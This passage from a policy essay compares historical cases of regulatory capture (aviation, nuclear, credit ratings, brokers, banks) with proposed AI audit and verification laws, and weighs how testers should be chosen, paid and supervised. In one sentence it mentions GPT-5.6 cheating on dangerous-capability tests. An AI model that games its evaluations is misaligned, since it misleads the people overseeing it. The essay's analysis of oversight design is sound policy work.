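According to an FAA figure quoted in the House report, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% over about 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death from an accident. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) found that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

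Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for some of the improvement in air safety, but regulators required much of the training and equipment, and independent investigations helped turn accidents into rules. Although the FAA deferred too much to Boeing, it was still part of a system that made flying far safer, which makes this weak rather than strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms.

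The American record worsened sharply in January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The government had recorded more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years. The FAA had designed the helicopter route and ran the control tower, so the warnings it failed to act on were about its own operations. Government-run AI testers would need outside scrutiny for the same reason, especially after the accident at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026.

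### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, TEPCO, maintained that nobody could have foreseen the disaster.

A commission appointed by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, rejected that defence in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. After 900 hours of hearings, it called the accident "clearly man-made". It said the regulators and TEPCO had "deliberately postponed decisions" or made decisions that suited themselves, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

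From 2006, TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all electricity there, but NISA did not make TEPCO act. In the early 1990s a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided that plants didn't need to prepare for a long blackout, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

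Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test better than the MAX does. The public clearly had an interest in a plant that could survive a tsunami, the regulators repeatedly put off stricter rules, and the industry lobbied them to do so. Officials knew less about the plants than the operators did, but they knew enough in 2006 to demand a remedy.

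The law had made capture easier by placing NISA within the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a strict decision by the regulator could undermine its own minister's policy. The commission attributed the root causes to the organisations and rules rather than to any individual's competence, according to Rappler. Replacing a few officials would therefore have done little to fix them.

In June 2012 parliament passed a law replacing both regulators with a more independent one, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. In 2024 the new authority, which belongs to the environment ministry, refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it. This was the first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules.

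CAISI, the American office that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. It differs from NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time of the Fukushima accident, because it cannot approve or block a model and has no long record of protecting the industry. But if Congress gave it the power to approve or block models, Fukushima would be a good reason to move it out of the department first.

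### The opposite complaint about the NRC

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over only the regulatory role. Critics now complain that the NRC has little reason to approve reactors because it has no responsibility for building them.

No power reactor whose developer first applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after 1975 began commercial operation until 2023, when the first of two new units opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. New designs have faced particularly slow and expensive reviews. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing an application, which it submitted at the end of 2016. The NRC completed the certification in January 2023. The NRC also charged applicants by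 the hour, so applicants bore most of the cost of a longer review.

But the NRC did license 14 large reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018, and companies have finished only the two at Vogtle. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand made most of the others unattractive. The Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late, mainly because of problems with construction and contractors. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

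In November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified NuScale's reactor design, the company and a group of utilities cancelled plans for its first American plant. The expected price of the electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few utilities had signed up.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction...* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The effect of regulation on construction costs is hard to isolate completely, since a rule change halfway through a project can leave workers waiting for new drawings. The complaint against the NRC is therefore strongest for new designs,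 and fairly weak as an explanation of why the United States built so few conventional reactors.

The NRC was not always cautious. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay. An agency that was slow to license new reactors could still be lenient with an old one when a shutdown would have had an immediate cost.

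Congress tried to change the incentives in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to license reactors efficiently and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The act also cut hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month target for decisions on some reactors at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors. By December, NRC staff had finished the safety review of TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming. The review took 18 months, nine months less than originally scheduled.

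That is good evidence that the old pace was partly a choice. But in June 2025 Trump also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners without giving a specific reason, and reviewers who fear for their jobs may meet a deadline by asking fewer questions. Only years of operation will show whether the faster reviews were as careful as the old ones.

The NRC's slowness had more to do with its mandate and fees than with capture or a shortage of engineers. An AI law could avoid the problem by requiring the regulator to consider the harm caused by delay, and by setting a deadline and a fixed fee for each review. A regulator with too few testers would still have to choose between missing the deadline and approving a model it hadn't properly examined, so the law would also have to provide the money to hire enough testers.

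### Credit ratings that the seller paid for

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to measure the effect of the change. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had the most incentive to raise ratings. This is unusually direct evidence that ratings depended on who paid for them.

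The consequences became disastrous once the agencies started rating large numbers of securities backed by home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed computer models and a lack of resources at Moody's despite its record profits. The models relied heavily on years when American house prices were rising. Even an agency with no conflict of interest might therefore have been too optimistic, though it would have had less reason to ignore the warnings.

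Bad law increased the damage. Government rules required banks and investment funds to hold bonds with certain ratings, so issuers had to buy a rating whether or not investors trusted it. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise the credit rating agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of their ratings or their methods.

Anthropic's October draft bill had a similar weakness because it gave the government no power over evaluators' standards. AI evaluators' tests are also immature, as the raters' models were, and an evaluator may have only a few possible customers.

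### Brokers who come back

FINRA's record is harder to judge, because no one can count the frauds its rules prevented. The best evidence comes from its public database of brokers, which *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as selling a customer an unsuitable investment, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

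FINRA had much of this information but left most of the offenders in the business. That doesn't prove capture, since a single settled complaint may not justify ending someone's career, and employers could look up the records before hiring. But the firms that paid FINRA's fees benefited from being able to hire these people, and some hired many of them.

Brokers could also ask an arbitrator to delete a complaint from the database. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to offend again. Customers who had already settled had little reason to object, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023. Better rules could have prevented much of the failure without changing who funded FINRA.

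Another of FINRA's failures came from the limits of its authority. From 2003 its predecessor received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. Stanford sold certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, and staff doubted whether these counted as securities under American law. FINRA's own review in 2009 criticised the staff for not investigating further. A body that reviews AI models only before public release could be similarly unsure of its authority when it hears that a company is using a dangerous model internally.

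An AI body should keep an incident record that companies can't quietly erase, but expelling members would be harder for it than for FINRA. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, most customers don't notice. If an AI body had a dozen members, expelling one could disrupt thousands of businesses, so it would need lesser penalties severe enough to deter misconduct.

### A bank that paid an eighth of its supervisor's budget

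The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, the largest of which was Washington Mutual. The bank paid the agency at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, including billions of dollars in high-risk mortgages, but the agency began no formal enforcement proceedings. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

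The Office of Thrift Supervision's examiners clearly knew enough to see the problems at Washington Mutual. Their superiors saw the relationship with the bank as "collaborative", according to evidence that Senator Carl Levin cited in American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. In a 2007 email, the agency's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Capture is a fair description, though Washington Mutual may not have had to do much to bring it about, because everyone at the agency knew that its funding came from the banks it supervised.

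The law made this dependence on fees more dangerous by letting banks choose their supervisor. A bank that moved took its fees with it, so a strict supervisor risked losing part of its budget to a lenient one. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the OTS from another federal agency. Congress abolished the OTS after the financial crisis.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, might have stepped in at Washington Mutual. It wanted a closer look at the bank, but the OTS resisted. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, found that an agreement between the agencies also restricted the FDIC's access to the information it needed. If CAISI or another federal office is to act as a check on an industry-funded AI body, it will need its own right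 to see the models and test results.

Funding an AI regulator through fees could also be risky. If 12 AI companies split the cost equally, each would pay about 8%. If they paid in proportion to revenue, which seems fairer to the smaller ones, the two or three largest could each pay a bigger share than Washington Mutual did.

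## How the tester is chosen, paid and supervised

Washington Mutual chose its own supervisor and paid a large part of that supervisor's budget. AI developers may soon have a similar relationship with their auditors, because the developer picks and pays the auditor under both the Illinois audit law and the main federal bill. The two differ more in what the auditor may see, who reads the findings and what happens after a bad report.

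### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

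The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, but the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send that version to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

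The audit is also limited to whether the company has a safety framework and follows it. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose the framework for Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, allows it to give useful help with a biological weapon in up to 50 of 1,000 attempts, and Heron does so in 30. The auditor would have to report that the company complied on that point.

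Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the audit provisions are well designed but expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules, and Bullock doubts that Illinois could run such a complex programme for companies based elsewhere.

### California makes it optional, and New York drops it

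California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set up a system for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do will choose the organisation and pay it a market rate that can't depend on the result. The law doesn't guarantee these auditors access to a model. They must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found.

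The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over models certified by a designated private body. In the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence a court can consider. This is much better for people harmed by a certified model, but it removes the main reason for a company to volunteer for an audit. A related measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

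New York's RAISE Act once required an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) still listed a yearly audit among the act's requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By July, DLA Piper was describing Illinois's law as the only one in the country with an audit requirement.

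New York instead has an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and will oversee the reporting of safety incidents when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will share its costs through assessments, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828*. They will therefore fund their own overseer, but unlike the savings banks before 2008, they can't take their fees to a more lenient one.

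New York's AI oversight office is very new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire on 21 September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By mid-November the office had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and had opened registration for developers. The state attorney general had also announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). For a while, the office and the unit will probably depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

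### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It was still a bill in December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

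The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check. The first is a yearly audit, much like Illinois's, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The text is unclear about whether the Commerce Department sees the auditor's full report. One clause lets the department see the report with redactions, while another seems to require the developer to send it an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts for publication.

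Under the second check, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would still choose the organisation and presumably pay it, though the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding to later rules. The organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, so it could object to Heron's limit of 50 in 1,000. It would report at least every six months, have access to staff and unredacted records, and examine models used only inside the company.

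The verifier would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to bargain over the wording. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another week to judge the response. The bill sets no fine for a response that the verifier considers inadequate. The department's rules might require the developer to fix the problem, but Congress would do better to put that duty in the statute.

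The earlier draft had the same weakness. Bullock noted that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could have penalised a developer for refusing an auditor access, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The draft was stronger in other respects. It would have given CAISI the job of licensing verifiers, $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and permission to pay experts above the ordinary government pay scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The FRONTIER Act contains no such funding, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

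| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the auditor | Does the government see the full report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | The developer | No explicit right |
| California SB 813 | Law; designation system due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody; no audit required | There is no report |
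| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill in committee | The developer | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill in committee | The developer, from a licensed list | Yes, on request |

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure by frontier developers. The override would take effect immediately, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin up to a year later. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state rules in force until the federal ones apply.

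### Who can act on a bad report

None of the three state laws makes the release of a model depend on an auditor's verdict. Illinois and New York forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly identifies the company and its owners, and filing it on time meets the requirement however dangerous the model is.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron's developer is large enough to need a licensed verifier, and on 10 June, nine days after release, the verifier finds such a risk. The verifier must tell the Secretary by 13 June. If the Secretary issues a provisional order that day, it takes effect immediately and can last until 28 July. The company can demand a hearing within the department, but until a final order replaces the provisional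 one, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings.

That is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's October draft, which would have made the government persuade a judge first. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests something in between, an emergency order that would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This seems the best of the three, because the government could act in time and would soon have to defend its evidence.

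Congress could also require CAISI to test every frontier model by a deadline, without the power to block any, and let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This would avoid the endless queue that critics of licensing fear. But if CAISI could test two models a month and received five, three would go on sale untested by CAISI, and nobody would have decided that they were safe. A company that wanted less scrutiny would only have to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget. The deadline would be easier to defend if CAISI had guaranteed funding and had to publish a list of the models it hadn't finished testing.

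### Private regulators that compete

The idea of licensed verifiers comes partly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would develop their own methods and compete for customers, and every AI company would have to hire one. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

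Like the industry-funded body that Hassabis proposed, private regulators could pay well and change their methods quickly. They could also try different approaches, and the government could compare the results. One might monitor a model continuously while another inspected the company's training process. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law.

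But a regulator can also attract customers by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust weren't the garages' customers. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

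Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by watching outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can count the crashes under each private regulator. It works much less well for a disaster that has never happened. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records for years, and the lenient one would have more customers.

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, used game theory to model a market in which the government rewards private regulators. Paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly in the model, because companies adjusted their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators then had little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they missed something they should have found.

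The FRONTIER Act has a similar penalty. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, but not once the public depends on the private verifiers. That distinction is sensible because a young industry may need help getting insurance, but it shouldn't be paid for careless work with no risk of being sued.

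### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. As in Illinois, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half the plants, picked at random, continued under the old rules. At the others, the researchers made several changes together:

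- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' readings; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their chimneys, when 59% actually did. An unusually large number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors were simply writing down acceptable figures.

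Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and were more honest where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Honest reports had this effect because the regulator read them and could order a plant to close. Most of the reduction came at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear.

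### Five laboratories instead of 473 factories

The experiment is strong evidence against letting a developer choose and pay its own auditor. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Checking a tester's work by repeating its measurements is also harder for AI. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, and if the readings differ greatly, one of them is probably wrong. Two competent teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because they wrote different prompts or, as METR found with GPT-5.6, because they scored cheating differently. A regulator could still rerun an auditor's tests and check whether the report described them truthfully. That would catch invented results but not a poor choice of tests.

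The small number of companies causes further problems. Perhaps five developers would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. If only three verifiers were qualified, assigning them at random would still give each developer a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient one. A verifier might also move from one developer to its closest competitor, taking knowledge of unreleased models with it.

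In one respect the small number helps. Five developers with two reports a year produce ten reports. If three of them were false and the government rechecked two at random, its chance of finding at least one false report would be

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 53%.

In Gujarat, rechecking everything would have been very expensive. Here, the government could recheck all ten.

ARI's blueprint comes closest to the Gujarat design. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, the developer would choose a private verifier for each type of risk to work alongside them. If enough good verifiers emerged, the government would assign a second private verifier to take over most of its own examiners' work. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would prompt a review. All fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. Only the government would ever decide whether a company's safety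 framework was good enough.

The blueprint also limits the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. In a market this small, such a limit could leave room for only one verifier. If five developers paid equal fees and the limit were 25%, a verifier with no other business would need at least four of them as clients. ARI avoids much of this problem by accrediting verifiers separately for five types of risk. With each risk examined twice at each company, verifiers would have 50 examinations to share instead of five.

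### Money and jobs

A central fund separates an auditor from its client, but the people who write the standards also need protection. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to keep AI companies' money out of standard-setting entirely. Under a compromise used in American accounting since 2002, listed companies pay a compulsory fee that supports both the body that sets accounting standards and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. Thousands of companies share the cost, and none can withhold its payment because it dislikes a rule. An AI fee would fall on far fewer companies, so Congress might have to fund part of the budget to stop any one company from dominating it.

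The PCAOB's history also shows the risk of staff leaving a regulator for a firm it inspects. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others at the board later leaked more. KPMG staff used the information to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company that hired a government tester could learn which secret questions would be used to test its next model.

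The usual remedy is a waiting period. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they were recently responsible for until a year after they leave the government. ARI would restrict such moves for both private and government examiners, and would rotate them among companies. A longer ban would give better protection but make the jobs harder to fill. Blumenthal's and Hawley's worries raised this conflict in 2023. Higher pay would ease it, so the salary provision in the Great American AI Act is also a safeguard against capture. Examiners should also have to sell any shares in AI companies, because a rising share price could influence them long before a job offer did.

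### Outsiders who can object

In most disputes between a company and its regulator, nobody represents the people who would suffer if both were wrong. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes admitting a public-interest group to the negotiations, showing it everything the regulator sees, and letting it sue if the regulator does nothing. Many American states already do something similar by paying an advocate to argue for consumers on electricity prices.

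An advocate in AI cases would need access to secrets, such as how a model helps to make a weapon. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has dealt with a similar problem since 2015 by appointing outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. An AI advocate could have the same clearance and the right to demand a written answer. Companies might capture the advocate too, but they would then have to win over two offices, including one whose only job would be to disagree.

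Publication lets many more people check a regulator's work, but redactions can make a report useless. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would redact the verifier's report before publishing it, and the Commerce Department could review the redactions if an official thought them too broad. The PCAOB uses publication as a penalty, keeping its criticisms of an accounting firm's internal controls secret for a year and publishing them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The same rule would suit AI security flaws, because publishing them early could help an attacker, but developers would have less reason to fix them if they stayed secret forever.

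Whistleblowers can reveal what a company keeps from its auditor. At Boeing, employees with delegated authority knew of problems with MCAS that the FAA never heard about. The Illinois law and California's SB 53 protect whistleblowers, but DLA Piper notes that the RAISE Act does not. The Great American AI Act would have protected employees who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considered that inadequate because a dangerous project may be legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

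The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it gives employees no new protection against dismissal if their company identifies them as the source. Adding Grassley's whistleblower language would cost the government almost nothing and make every other source of information in the bill more reliable. The protection should also cover the verifiers' employees, who would be the first to know if their firm had softened a report to keep a client.

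### A regulator the president can dismiss

Congress used to make some regulators partly independent by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for serious failings, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any such failing, and in June 2026 the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in his favour. Congress can still create a five-member commission with long terms, but outside the Federal Reserve, the president can now dismiss members before their terms end without alleging a serious failing.

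Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who licensed the verifiers, and would alone decide whether to suspend a model. The bill does limit how a president could use this power against a disfavoured company. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, tell Congress within three days and eventually defend a final order in court. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would rule out another order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, at least if the government cited such a risk as its reason.

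These limits do not stop a president from protecting a favoured company, because that only requires the Secretary not to act. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1985, judges have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Congress could make inaction more visible by requiring the Secretary to explain in writing, within a few days, any decision not to act on a verifier's warning.

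Some protection can also come from people the president can't dismiss, such as private verifiers, although a hostile under secretary could look for grounds to revoke their licences. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. It could publish embarrassing findings but not enforce anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

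State attorneys general are the most useful of these outsiders, since they answer to their own voters and can go to court. The FRONTIER Act would let them receive the verifiers' reports and sue a developer for breaking the rules. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to help a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting state cases continue alongside the federal one, or by requiring a judge to find any federal settlement adequate before it ended the states' cases.
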